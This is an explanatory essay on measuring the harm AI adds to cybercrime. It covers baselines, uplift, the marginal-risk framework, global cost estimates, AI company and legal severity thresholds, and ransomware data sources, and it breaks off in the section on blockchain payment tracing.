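# Using existing cybercrime base rates to judge the added harm of AI offensive capability

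## What does it mean to measure AI's added harm against a cybercrime baseline?

Cybercrime includes attacks on computers and data, as well as older crimes, mainly fraud, that criminals now commit online. It was a large business long before capable AI systems were available. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, AI developers have reported criminals using such systems to write phishing messages (emails that trick people into giving up money or passwords), research victims and debug malicious code. How much harm this adds is now a practical question for AI companies and governments. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) note in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, that some of them want to set a level of harm that would trigger extra safety measures. Nobody has settled whether that level should be a 10% rise in cybercrime, a doubling or something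 else.

To measure AI's added harm, researchers estimate how much cybercrime there would be without AI and how far AI raises the total above that baseline. They can't count the added harm directly, because a company that loses its files to an attacker with a chatbot looks much like one that loses them to an attacker without one, and no record shows whether the attack would have failed without the chatbot. Most of the difficulty lies in estimating the baseline.

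### The basic terms

A base rate is how often a kind of crime happens, or what it costs, in a stated population and period, such as the number of ransomware attacks per thousand British firms in a year. A baseline is the level of harm against which analysts measure a change. They often use past base rates as the baseline, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) relies heavily on them for this. But two analysts with the same data can choose different baselines.

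The counterfactual is what would have happened in the same period without AI, or without one particular model. Added harm is actual harm minus counterfactual harm. Much of the literature calls this marginal harm, or marginal risk when the harm is in the future. Uplift is the proportion by which AI increases a quantity such as an attacker's chance of success, the number of attacks, the damage from each attack or the total harm. Readers can't interpret a claim of "30% uplift" without knowing which quantity it refers to.

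### Crimes and costs

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's systems so that the attacker can demand payment. In data extortion, the attacker demands payment for not publishing stolen data, with or without locking any systems. A data breach is the theft or exposure of data that an organisation holds. In business email compromise, a criminal poses by email as an executive or supplier, often from a hijacked account, and tricks a company into sending money to the wrong account. Investment fraud persuades people to put their savings into something worthless or imaginary. According to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, money lost to investment fraud in 2025 moved mainly through cryptocurrency, while money lost to business email compromise moved mainly through wire transfers.

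One attack can fall under several of these headings. A gang that copies a hospital's patient records, locks its computers and threatens to publish the records has carried out a data breach, a ransomware attack and data extortion. Statistics on any one of these may or may not include the attack.

Researchers usually sort cybercrimes by how much they depend on computers. Cyber-dependent crime, such as ransomware, targets computers or data and could not exist without them. Cyber-assisted crime is an older kind of crime, chiefly fraud, carried out with the help of technology. The definitions of these terms vary between sources. The National Academies' *Cybercrime Classification and Measurement* (2025) found no universally agreed definition of cybercrime. It describes one common scheme in which fraud is "cyber-enabled", while "cyber-assisted" means that the computer was incidental to a crime in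 the physical world. Lukosiute and colleagues use "cyber-assisted" in the wider sense that includes fraud.

They also give a good reason to include fraud, which discussions of AI hacking tend to leave out. Most data thieves want personal records that they can sell for use in fraud. Part of the harm from a cyber-dependent crime therefore occurs later as a cyber-assisted crime, when a buyer uses the records to steal from someone who never dealt with the hacker.

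Lukosiute and colleagues divide costs into four kinds in the same GovAI report. In a ransomware attack on a hospital, the ransom is a direct cost, meaning money that passes from victim to criminal. Consultants, legal fees and replacement machines are response costs. The hospital's spending on preventing attacks is a defence cost. Cancelled operations, lost income, deaths and damaged trust are indirect costs, which they leave out of their total because estimates of them depend so much on judgement. The choice of which costs to count can determine whether an effect of AI is visible. If hospitals buy better protection because of AI, and attackers then gain nothing from their new tools, attacks and ransoms stay flat while defence costs rise.

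### An invented example

Suppose a country had 900 ransomware attacks two years ago and 1,000 this year. Criminals used AI in 600 of this year's attacks, and 950 attacks would have happened this year if there had been no AI. The rise is 100 attacks, the AI share is 60%, and the added harm, counted in attacks, is 50.

The rise overstates AI's contribution because 50 of the extra 100 attacks had other causes, perhaps more gangs entering the trade or more firms putting vulnerable software online. The share of attacks that used AI overstates it even more. If the 400 attacks without AI would have happened anyway, then so would 550 of the 600 attacks with it, since the criminals would have written their own emails or bought a ready-made tool. AI therefore caused only 50 of the 600 attacks that used it, or one in twelve.

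It would be a mistake to treat the rise as a safe upper limit, though. Had the police broken up a large gang in the meantime, the number of attacks without AI might have fallen to 800, and AI would then have added 200, twice the visible rise. The observable figures fit any of these cases:

| Attacks this year without AI (nobody can observe this) | Rise over two years | AI share | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
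| 800 | 100 | 60% | 200 |
| 950 | 100 | 60% | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 60% | 0 |
| 1,050 | 100 | 60% | −50 |

The last row is possible because defenders use AI too. If AI stops more attacks than it enables, a world without any AI would have more crime. "Without AI" is therefore ambiguous until the analyst specifies whether only criminals lack AI or everyone does.

Real statistics on AI use resemble the 600 in this example. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, or IC3, collects voluntary reports from victims and can now attach the descriptor "AI Related" to a complaint. Its report for 2025 was the first with a section on AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. The descriptor records that the criminal used AI, whether or not the fraud would have worked without it.

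### Compared with what?

Comparing this year with an earlier year is easy because both figures exist, but the difference reflects everything that changed in between. After ChatGPT's release, for example, IC3 saw no notable increase in reported phishing attacks in 2023 over 2022, although one might naively expect a large jump, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) note in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a provider of free web domains.

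A shock like that lowers the number of attacks that would have happened without AI as well as the number that did happen, so AI could have added phishing attacks in 2023 even though the total fell. Lukošiūtė and Swanda lean towards another explanation, that writing the email was never what held phishers back. They allow that criminals may instead have been slow to adopt the tools. We can't tell from the trend alone which explanation is right.

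Most people think of AI's added harm as the difference between this year's harm from cybercrime and what it would have been without any AI. Researchers have to estimate the second figure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes a "baseline world" in which criminals have no AI or get negligible benefit from it. The paper bases this world largely on statistics from the previous two or three years, before criminals had widely adopted AI. In the invented example, using the past figure of 900 instead of the correct 950 doubles the estimate of added harm from 50 to 100. Using past data this way is reasonable where little besides AI has changed, or where the analyst can correct for what has. It gets harder to defend each year, because the last period without much criminal use of AI is further in the past.

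A company deciding whether to release a model faces a narrower question, which is how many attacks would happen this year without that one model. Say that criminals used the model in 200 of the 1,000 attacks. If it had never existed, most of those criminals would have used a rival product, and 990 attacks would still have happened. The model's added harm is therefore 10 attacks, and this is the figure relevant to its release. A country deciding how much to worry about AI and cybercrime would look instead at the 50 attacks that AI as a whole added.

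### The marginal-risk framework

The comparison with a world that lacks one model, or one class of models, owes its current form to Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They were writing about a dispute over open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) anyone can download. Critics would show that an open model gave out dangerous information, and defenders would reply that the same information was on the web. Kapoor and colleagues defined marginal risk as the extent to which open models raise the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or existing technologies such as web search. Their framework has six steps, which they worked through for AI that finds software vulnerabilities automatically:

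1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and with what resources. Here the attackers range from individual hackers to states.
2. Establish the existing risk without open models. Attackers already had automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks.
3. Establish the existing defences. Firms layer their protections, run the same tools on their own code and pay bounties to people who report flaws.
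4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated vulnerability detection with an open model.
5. Judge how easily defenders could counter the new risk. Language models had already extended the coverage of one popular fuzzer.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. One was that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools.

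Kapoor and colleagues concluded in February 2024 that the marginal risk was low, but findings from the fourth and sixth steps go out of date quickly. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, GPT-4o solved 12.5% in May 2024, while Murray, Quarks and colleagues give about 60% for Claude 4.5 in late 2025. The framework has held up better than that conclusion. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. Those six could not demonstrate an added risk on their own, though this did not make them wrong. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover risks that nobody has thought of.

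"Marginal risk" can be measured against different reference points. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) uses the term for threats beyond traditional attack methods, so its baseline is the risk without AI. But *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic and OpenAI defended this practice by arguing that strict safeguards on one's own model do little to lower the total risk once a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

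That argument has some force for a single release but can go badly wrong over many. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, warn that each model can look incrementally safe against a "post-AI" baseline while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. For example, ten releases that each add 1% to the harm before them add about 10.5% together through compounding, though no single release shows more than 1%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accordingly rejects the practice of judging each open-weight release against the developer's previous one.

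Practice has not caught up with these warnings. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers still use inconsistent baselines, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models.

### The basic formula

Lukosiute and colleagues reduce the estimate to two inputs:

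**added harm = baseline harm × uplift**

In the invented example, 1,000 attacks occurred and 950 would have occurred without AI, so the uplift is 50 ÷ 950, or about 5.3%. Added harm is this uplift multiplied by the baseline, which has to be the 950 attacks expected without AI. Multiplying the observed 1,000 by 5.3% gives 53 instead of 50. That error is small, but it grows with AI's effect. If AI had doubled attacks from 500 to 1,000, the uplift would be 100%, and the same mistake would give an added harm of 1,000 attacks instead of 500.

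Baseline harm is a sum over types of crime. For each type, the analyst multiplies the number of potential victims by the share who become victims and by the average cost of an incident. The number of potential victims usually comes from a census or a business register. The share has to include people who never report the crime, and the average cost must not come only from famous cases. The analyst also has to state which of the four kinds of cost the total includes, and exclude AI's effect from it. Lukosiute and colleagues estimate the worldwide figure at roughly $500 billion a year, with a very wide margin of error.

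Measuring uplift requires evidence of causation, which crime statistics seldom contain. Both SaferAI papers, the methodology and its application to cybercrime, split uplift into changes in four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. The factors multiply, so 10% more attempts and 10% more damage per success result in 21% more harm.

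Counting attacks misses the damage factor. Suppose that, of the 1,000 attacks in the example, the 600 with AI cost $110,000 each and the other 400 cost $100,000 each. Actual harm is $106 million. Without AI, every attack would have cost $100,000 and total harm would have been $95 million, so the uplift in harm is nearly 12%, more than double the uplift in attacks.

The most direct evidence comes from uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without AI. Murray and colleagues consider these studies among the most comprehensive sources, but also expensive and soon out of date, so they use benchmarks and expert judgement instead. A benchmark score does not directly measure the term in the formula. Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that a model's capability has to be combined with how often criminals use it and the consequences when they do.

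Finally, the uplift and the baseline have to describe the same crime. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) want added risk stated in absolute terms because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. Victims reported losses of $8.6 billion from investment fraud and $32.3 million from ransomware to IC3 for 2025, according to CyberScoop. A 5% uplift would add about $430 million to the reported fraud losses and $1.6 million to the reported ransomware losses. IC3's ransomware figure leaves out the cost of repairing systems, and including it would narrow the gap by an unknown amount.

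## How large is cybercrime today, and how big a rise would count as severe?

Lukosiute and colleagues estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between $100 billion and $1 trillion. From that $500 billion base, a rise of about 20% due to AI would add $100 billion of harm a year, and a rise of 0.2% would add $1 billion. Company policies and laws on severe harm use figures close to both amounts, although some count only the damage from a single incident.

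The $500 billion has three parts: about $200 billion in losses and response costs for businesses and public bodies, $200 billion that criminals take from individuals, and $100 billion of spending on prevention. Lukosiute and colleagues compared 27 estimates, 20 of which they calculated from other people's data. For the two larger parts they chose victimisation surveys, in which a sample of people or firms say whether they were victims. These surveys include losses that were never reported to the police. But each covers one country, so the researchers scaled the results up to the world, and most of the $500 billion comes from that scaling.

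### Business losses

The business figure starts from the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025), which covered 2,180 businesses with employees. Some 43% of them had noticed a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. Of those, 16% had suffered a negative outcome, such as stolen money or lost access to files, and these firms put the cost of their most disruptive incident at £8,260 on average. Multiplying the three numbers gives about £568, or $726, for the average British business, including all those that lost nothing. Four more steps turn this into a world total:

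| Step | Multiplier | Where the multiplier comes from | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst incident, per business | – | Survey | $726 |
| All incidents in the year | × 3 | Judgement | $2,178 |
| All UK businesses with employees | × 1.43 million | Official business count | $3.1 billion |
| Whole UK economy, with the public sector | × 1.8 | Judgement | $5.6 billion |
| World | × 32 | Judgement | $179 billion |

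Lukosiute and colleagues round this to $200 billion. About $125 billion of it is the cost of responding to attacks, and the rest is mostly money that went to criminals.

The tripling leaves the most room for error. The survey recorded the cost of only each firm's worst incident, yet affected firms had roughly 20 attacks a year on average. The world total would be $60 billion if only the worst attack cost anything (a multiplier of 1), and $1.2 trillion if all 20 cost the same. Lukosiute and colleagues think the truth is nearer the low end, because the worst incident probably accounts for much of a firm's yearly cost. That is reasonable, but they have no data that favour 3 over 2, which would give $120 billion, or 5, which would give $300 billion.

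They get the 1.8 from government spending, which equals about 44% of the UK economy. They assume that hospitals, councils and ministries suffer cybercrime in proportion to that share. That share is probably too large for this purpose, since government spending includes pensions and benefits, which go straight to households.

The last multiplier is the ratio of the world's gross domestic product (GDP) to Britain's. Scaling by GDP makes some sense because richer countries offer criminals more to steal. But countries also differ in their defences, their use of computers and their enemies. Lukosiute and colleagues cite the security company Kaspersky, which found that ransomware was less common than average in Russia and nearby countries, probably because many of the gangs operate from Russia. Only $3.1 billion of the $179 billion belongs to the kind of business that the survey covered. The British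 statisticians caution that any extrapolation from their cost data is likely to have very wide margins of error. Lukosiute and colleagues accept this because they want only the right order of magnitude.

Even the £8,260 average is uncertain. Cybercrime losses have a heavy tail, meaning a few very large events make up much of the total. Fewer than 80 large businesses supplied cost data, and "large" covers everything from 250 employees to more than 100,000. Including one giant company that had suffered a bad attack could raise the average sharply.

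The government's statisticians have since reached a similar view and stopped publishing average costs. They explained that the costs are so skewed, and the sampling error so high, that the mean is not a robust indicator, and that it could reveal individual firms' losses. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) again found that 43% of businesses had a breach. Of those, 19% had a negative outcome, which is not a statistically significant change from 16%.

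They now publish the median and several percentiles. Among businesses that suffered an outcome, the median cost of the worst incident was £560, three quarters lost £3,000 or less, and the top 5% lost £15,000 or more. These figures come from only 169 businesses. The median describes the typical victim better than the mean did, but nobody can calculate a total from these figures. If nine firms lose £500 each and one loses £1 million, the median is £500, and multiplying it by ten gives £5,000, while the true total is just over £1 million.

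The business estimate therefore depends on a statistic that its producers no longer consider fit to publish. Using the new 19% in the old calculation would raise the estimate from $179 billion to $213 billion, but this still uses last year's mean. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026) found the survey clear and insightful overall, and recommended that the government state margins of error more plainly.

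### Individual losses

*A Large-Scale Measurement of Cybercrime Against Individuals* (Breen, Herley and Redmiles, 2022) reports a survey of a nationally representative sample of 11,953 Americans. The survey covered six crimes: goods that never arrived, buyers who never paid, extortion, overpayment scams, advance-fee fraud (in which the victim pays up front for a promised benefit) and bank or card fraud. For each crime, Lukosiute and colleagues multiplied the share of people who lost money by the average loss. The six results add up to about $49 per adult per year.

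Bank and card fraud makes up $38 of the $49. About 1.1% of respondents had lost money to it, and they lost $3,546 each on average. Goods that never arrived were three times as common but added less than $4, because the average loss was $117. Ignoring the survey's weighting, 1.1% is about 130 people. If one of them had lost an extra $100,000, the worldwide estimate would be about $35 billion higher.

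To get from $49 to a world total, Lukosiute and colleagues take these steps:

1. Multiply by 1.25 for inflation between 2020, when the survey took place, and 2024.
2. Divide by the share of all cybercrime against individuals that the six crimes represent.
3. Multiply by 267 million American adults.
4. Multiply by 3.8, the ratio of world GDP to American GDP.

The published calculation contradicts itself at the second step. The table of inputs lists the share as 14%, the formula in the same table divides by 30%, and the printed answer of $240 billion matches neither. It would require a share of about 26%. Redoing the arithmetic, and adding $200 billion for businesses and $100 billion for prevention, gives:

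| Share that the six crimes represent | Individual losses | Total cost of cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (the formula) | $207 billion | $507 billion |
| About 26% (implied by the printed answer) | $240 billion | $540 billion |
| 14% (the table) | $444 billion | $744 billion |

The headline figure of $200 billion for individuals is consistent with the 30% figure. Using 14% instead raises the total by nearly half, but keeps it within the 90% interval.

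It isn't obvious which share is right. Breen and colleagues calculated 30% from the number of complaints of each type that Americans made to the FBI. Lukosiute and colleagues write in one place that complaints for 2024 give a similar result, and in another that the share fell to 14% by 2024. They cite an Appendix C for the 14%, but their report ends with Appendix B.

The 30% share at least dates from roughly the same period as the survey, so $207 billion is best read as 2020 losses in 2024 prices. The 14% share is meant to account for crimes that have grown since then, such as cryptocurrency investment fraud, but it works only if the six original crimes have stayed at their 2020 level.

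Both versions also treat a share of complaints as if it were a share of the money lost. A victim of investment fraud usually loses far more than someone whose parcel never came, so the six crimes probably account for a smaller share of the money than of the complaints. This suggests that $207 billion is too low for 2024. Refunds push the estimate too high, because victims generally state what they lost at the time and some later get the money back, although with card fraud the bank may then bear the loss.

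Lukosiute and colleagues made a rough check based on criminals' revenue, using the compounds in Southeast Asia and elsewhere where gangs force trafficked people to run online scams. The United States Institute of Peace had estimated the compounds' revenue at $63.9 billion a year, assuming $350 a day per worker. Lukosiute and colleagues could find no source for the $350 and tried two other methods. If 370,000 to 500,000 workers all met the monthly quotas that escapees describe, they would bring in $111 billion to $300 billion a year. That is almost certainly too high, and nobody knows how often workers meet their quotas. An estimate based on the ransoms that gangs demand for releasing workers gives $0.7 billion to $35 billion a year.

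Lukosiute and colleagues guess that the true figure is between $35 billion and $111 billion. If so, $200 billion for all cybercrime against individuals is plausible, but this check is too loose to distinguish $200 billion from $400 billion.

### Prevention and the total

To estimate the cost of prevention, Lukosiute and colleagues averaged three market-research figures for worldwide security spending in 2024: $193 billion from Gartner, $244 billion from IDC and $155 billion from Forrester. The average is about $200 billion. The firms sell their full reports at high prices, so the methods behind these figures are not public. Part of the spending pays for cleaning up after attacks, which the business figure already includes. Lukosiute and colleagues had no data on the size of that share and assumed it was half.

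Prevention spending therefore comes to $100 billion, and could be as much as $200 billion. It might be higher still, because Lukosiute and colleagues interpret the market figures as security companies' revenues, which would leave out the wages of firms' own security staff.

The 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion is also a judgement. Lukosiute and colleagues did not calculate it from the uncertainty in each input, and the outline at the start of their report gives a narrower range, $200 billion to $550 billion. The wider range is easier to defend, because two plausible changes, raising the ×3 for repeat incidents to ×5 and lowering the 30% share to 14%, would bring the total to about $840 billion.

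### Scaling up from complaints to the FBI

Many people estimate cybercrime from complaint data, such as victims' reports to the FBI's complaint centre, IC3. In 2024, IC3 received nearly 860,000 complaints, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues scale these losses up to a world estimate of about $630 billion. They assume that 10% of US losses are reported to IC3, so they multiply the total by 10, then by 3.8, the ratio of world GDP to US GDP.

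The 10% comes from a former head of IC3, who said that complaints in 2016 represented 10% to 12% of American victims. Nobody outside IC3 knows how it arrived at this range, though British estimates are similar, at 14% for fraud (National Crime Agency) and 10% to 18% for businesses (surveys).

These are shares of victims or crimes, but the calculation needs the share of losses that is reported. Suppose ten people fall for scams. One loses $10,000 and reports it, while the other nine lose $500 each and don't report it. The reporting rate is 10%, so the usual method multiplies the reported $10,000 by 10 and gets $100,000, although the ten people lost only $14,500 in total.

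Some evidence suggests that unreported crimes are smaller than reported ones. According to the UK government, 72% of British businesses that told no outsider about their most disruptive breach said it was not significant enough. But some victims of very large frauds also stay silent out of shame. Lukosiute and colleagues estimate a lower limit of about $70 billion by assuming that 90% of losses are reported to IC3, which they consider extreme.

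The $630 billion estimate from complaints and the $500 billion estimate from surveys measure different things, so their similarity doesn't show that the two methods agree. Complaints to IC3 mostly cover money that went to criminals, while the $500 billion also includes response costs and prevention. The comparable part of the survey-based estimate is about $275 billion, made up of $200 billion from individuals and $75 billion from businesses. The two methods would match only if about 23% of stolen money appeared in IC3's complaints, which is quite possible if people report large losses more often than small ones.

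Using surveys doesn't fully remove the problem of under-reporting, because the 30% and 14% shares in the estimate for individuals both come from complaints to IC3. If victims of investment fraud report less often than victims of card fraud, the shares are wrong.

### Where the trillions come from

Some published estimates are much larger. In 2018 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published three models that put the total cost at $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues argue that these figures measure exposure, meaning what attackers could destroy or steal, rather than what they actually destroy or steal in a year.

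The first two RAND models estimate how much of each economic sector's property, income and ideas is open to attack, and how much of that an attack would destroy. Neither model includes the chance that an attack happens. This is like estimating a city's yearly fire losses by adding up the damage from a fire in every house.

The $799 billion model bases its estimate of what is open to attack on about 50 Dutch companies. The $10.1 trillion model treats all assets as open to attack, which RAND acknowledged would include a cornfield.

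RAND based its $22.5 trillion model on a commercial database of about 900 cyber incidents between 2005 and 2015, mainly ones that were bad enough to attract publicity or that companies had to disclose. It calculated the fraction of revenue each victim lost and applied those fractions to the output of whole sectors, as though every company had such an incident. The result, about 22% of world GDP, can't be a yearly loss. RAND did not set out to measure one, and its figures may still help with planning for worst cases.

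Another popular number comes from the commercial publisher Cybersecurity Ventures, whose *Global Cybercrime Damage Cost Predictions in USD, 2025 to 2031* (2025) puts the damage at $10.5 trillion for 2025, about 21 times the estimate by Lukosiute and colleagues. Its figures grow by about 15% a year between 2021 and 2025 and by only 2.5% a year after that. One commenter in a forum discussion, *Is cybercrime really costing trillions per year*, pointed out that "cost" can mean the money people actually lose and spend, or how much larger the economy would be without cybercrime. The second meaning gives a larger number, and nobody can check it against bank records or survey answers.

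If an analyst used $10.5 trillion as the baseline, a 1% rise would add $105 billion of harm. An inflated baseline makes any percentage rise look more alarming.

### How large a rise would reach each threshold

With a baseline and a threshold in dollars, the rise that AI would have to cause is the threshold divided by the baseline:

| Baseline per year | Rise that adds $100 billion | Rise that adds $10 billion | Rise that adds $1 billion |
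|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion (low end of the interval) | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| $500 billion (central estimate) | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |
| $744 billion (with the 14% share) | 13% | 1.3% | 0.13% |
| $1 trillion (high end of the interval) | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

Lukosiute and colleagues are correct that a 20% rise in cybercrime would add $100 billion under their central estimate, but under other estimates, adding $100 billion could take anything from a 10% rise to a doubling. They describe 20% as a relatively modest increase that criminals could reach by carrying out their current activities more efficiently, a description that would be much harder to apply to a doubling.

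The percentages also assume that every part of the baseline rises together. If AI raised losses and response costs but not spending on prevention, losses and response costs would have to rise by 25% to add $100 billion. If AI helped only with crimes against individuals, the cost of those crimes would have to rise by half. However, the baseline leaves out indirect costs, and including them would lower the percentage needed.

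### What company policies and laws count as severe

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety policy, defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or "hundreds of billions of dollars" in economic damage. Lukosiute and colleagues treat this as a $100 billion threshold. Read literally, the phrase means at least $200 billion, a 40% rise on their central estimate. They note that Anthropic's first safety policy mentioned a similar level of damage, but that Anthropic had dropped the explicit figure by 2025.

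OpenAI's definition does not require the damage to come from one incident, but the policy's strictest tracking applies only to dangers that meet five criteria, and two of them fit everyday cybercrime poorly. The harm must be "net new", meaning that the tools of about 2021 could not have produced the same outcome. Ordinary phishing fails that test, though a huge increase in phishing might pass, because OpenAI counts a new scale or a lower cost as new. The harm must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", and a gradual rise in fraud over several years is arguably neither.

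Yet one of OpenAI's thresholds for cyber capabilities is about this kind of growth. A model reaches the "High" level, at which it needs strong safeguards before release, if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. OpenAI describes the danger at this level as a larger volume of existing attacks. The policy could cover many small crimes, but it doesn't clearly include them.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. The first document remains the foundation, so the company now uses two definitions whose dollar figures differ by a factor of at least 200.

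The lower figure follows California law. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, the harm must also arise "from a single incident" that involves a frontier model doing one of several listed things.

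xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set a similar figure before SB 53 became law. Its August 2025 risk management framework focused on requests that risked more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damages (xAI, 2025). The damage had to come from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure, so ordinary fraud and most ransomware did not count, however large their total losses. A new framework in December 2025 covered malicious use and loss of control more generally, and included catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it (xAI, 2025). A further version took effect on 30 June (xAI, 2026).

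The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes a cyber category, which Lukosiute and colleagues quote as the risk of "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks". The category has no dollar figure and does not say that the harm must come from one catastrophe, so they argue that it could cover a large increase in smaller attacks that together threaten society. That reading is plausible, but most phishing is not "sophisticated", and a romance scam is hardly a cyber-attack. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also finds the European approach to harm broader than that of American bills, which use thresholds of more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion.

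| Document | Economic threshold | Must it be one incident? | Could many small crimes count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No | Possibly |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | $1 billion | Yes, for the dollar figure | Possibly, since its cyber category also mentions attack scaling |
| xAI, August 2025 framework | Over $1 billion | Not stated | Only attacks on critical infrastructure |
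| California, SB 53 | Over $1 billion | Yes | No, unless they form one incident |
| EU Code of Practice, cyber category | None | No | Possibly, if they are sophisticated attacks |

How much the single-incident rule excludes depends on what counts as one incident. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 spread by itself from computer to computer, and high estimates put its cost at $10 billion. Most people would call that one incident with many victims. If a thousand separate gangs each used the same chatbot to steal $1 million, the total would be $1 billion, but it would be hard to call that a single incident.

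### Should small crimes be added together?

The main reason to add up losses from separate cybercrimes is that many small ones can cost victims as much as one large attack. A million frauds of $2,000 each cost $2 billion in total, but they don't meet California's dollar threshold as a single $2 billion attack would. Even on cautious estimates, a year of ordinary cybercrime costs more than ten times as much as WannaCry did. A policy that covers only single incidents therefore leaves out most of the harm. Lukosiute and colleagues add that a general rise in attacks could strain defenders and erode trust in digital systems.

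However, there is a good argument for treating sudden disasters differently. If fraud rises over two years, banks can change their checks, police can pursue the gangs, and AI companies can tighten their safeguards. None of this helps much with an attack that suddenly shuts down a power grid. OpenAI's requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable makes sense as a way to reserve the strictest measures for cases where it would be too late to respond.

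A $1 billion threshold would also lose its purpose if it applied to the sum of small crimes. That is 0.2% of the central estimate, and email, instant payments and cryptocurrency have each very likely helped criminals by more than that. Almost any popular AI model might cross such a threshold, so it would do little to identify the dangerous ones. Lukosiute and colleagues list $1 billion with $10 billion and $100 billion as if all three measured the same thing, but in SB 53 the $1 billion applies to a single incident.

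A small rise in total harm is also harder to prove. Investigators can examine a single attack and sometimes find out which model the attacker used, but a 2% rise in worldwide fraud leaves nothing comparable to examine. Lukosiute and colleagues concede that cost data are too uncertain to show such a rise, so they propose watching other indicators. If small harms count, small benefits should count too. A model that helps criminals steal an extra $5 billion but helps banks stop $8 billion of fraud has lowered total losses.

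These objections are reasons not to use $1 billion as the limit for accumulated harm, but they don't justify ignoring accumulated harm. An extra $100 billion a year would be severe however many crimes it took. A threshold for accumulated harm would have to be well above $1 billion, subtract the harm AI prevents, and cover a stated period. OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't include a period. The period matters because an extra $100 billion in one year raises annual harm by 20%, while the same amount spread evenly over ten years raises it by 2%. The threshold would also have to specify whether it applies to one model or to AI as a whole, because many models could each stay below the limit and together exceed it.

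## Can ransomware figures serve as a baseline?

The $500 billion estimate covers all cybercrime and is very uncertain. Ransomware looks like a better source for a baseline, because several organisations publish figures on it every quarter or year. The figures come from the gangs' websites, payments traced on blockchains, firms that help victims respond, and complaints to the FBI. In the third quarter of 2026 they seemed to conflict, because gangs named more victims than ever but few victims paid.

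### Victims named on leak sites

Extortion gangs run leak sites, web pages where they name victims and threaten to publish their data. Security companies count the names. Two counts set records in the third quarter of 2026. The research site Comparitech counted 2,627 claimed attacks, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026). The security company Check Point counted 2,830 victims, according to *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026), up 78% from 1,590 a year earlier (The Hacker News, 2025).

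These counts leave out many victims who pay. Leaked chat logs from one gang, the Silent Ransom Group, identified several victims that had paid to keep the attacks secret, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026).

Gangs also have a reason to inflate their lists of victims, since a long list frightens the next victim. The response firm Arete told Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, that several groups in 2025 reposted old victims or copied names from other groups' sites. Victims had confirmed only 247 of Comparitech's 2,627 attacks, or 9%. Most of the others may still be real, because companies often prefer not to disclose attacks.

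The companies that count the names mostly sell security products, so large totals suit them too. Their counts also differ. For the first half of 2026, Check Point's two quarterly counts add up to 4,261 victims. Bitdefender counted 4,641, according to Inside IT's *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr* (2026), and Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) gives 6,256. An analyst who took last year's figure from Check Point and this year's from Flashpoint could find a 47% rise even if the number of victims had not changed.

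### Payments traced on blockchains

Gangs usually demand cryptocurrency, and most cryptocurrencies record every transaction on a public ledger. Tracing companies work out which addresses belong to gangs and add up the money those addresses receive, so gangs can't inflate the total by boasting. The companies sell their services to investigators and banks, so they gain if the problem looks large. However, their first totals tend to be too low because identifying addresses takes time.

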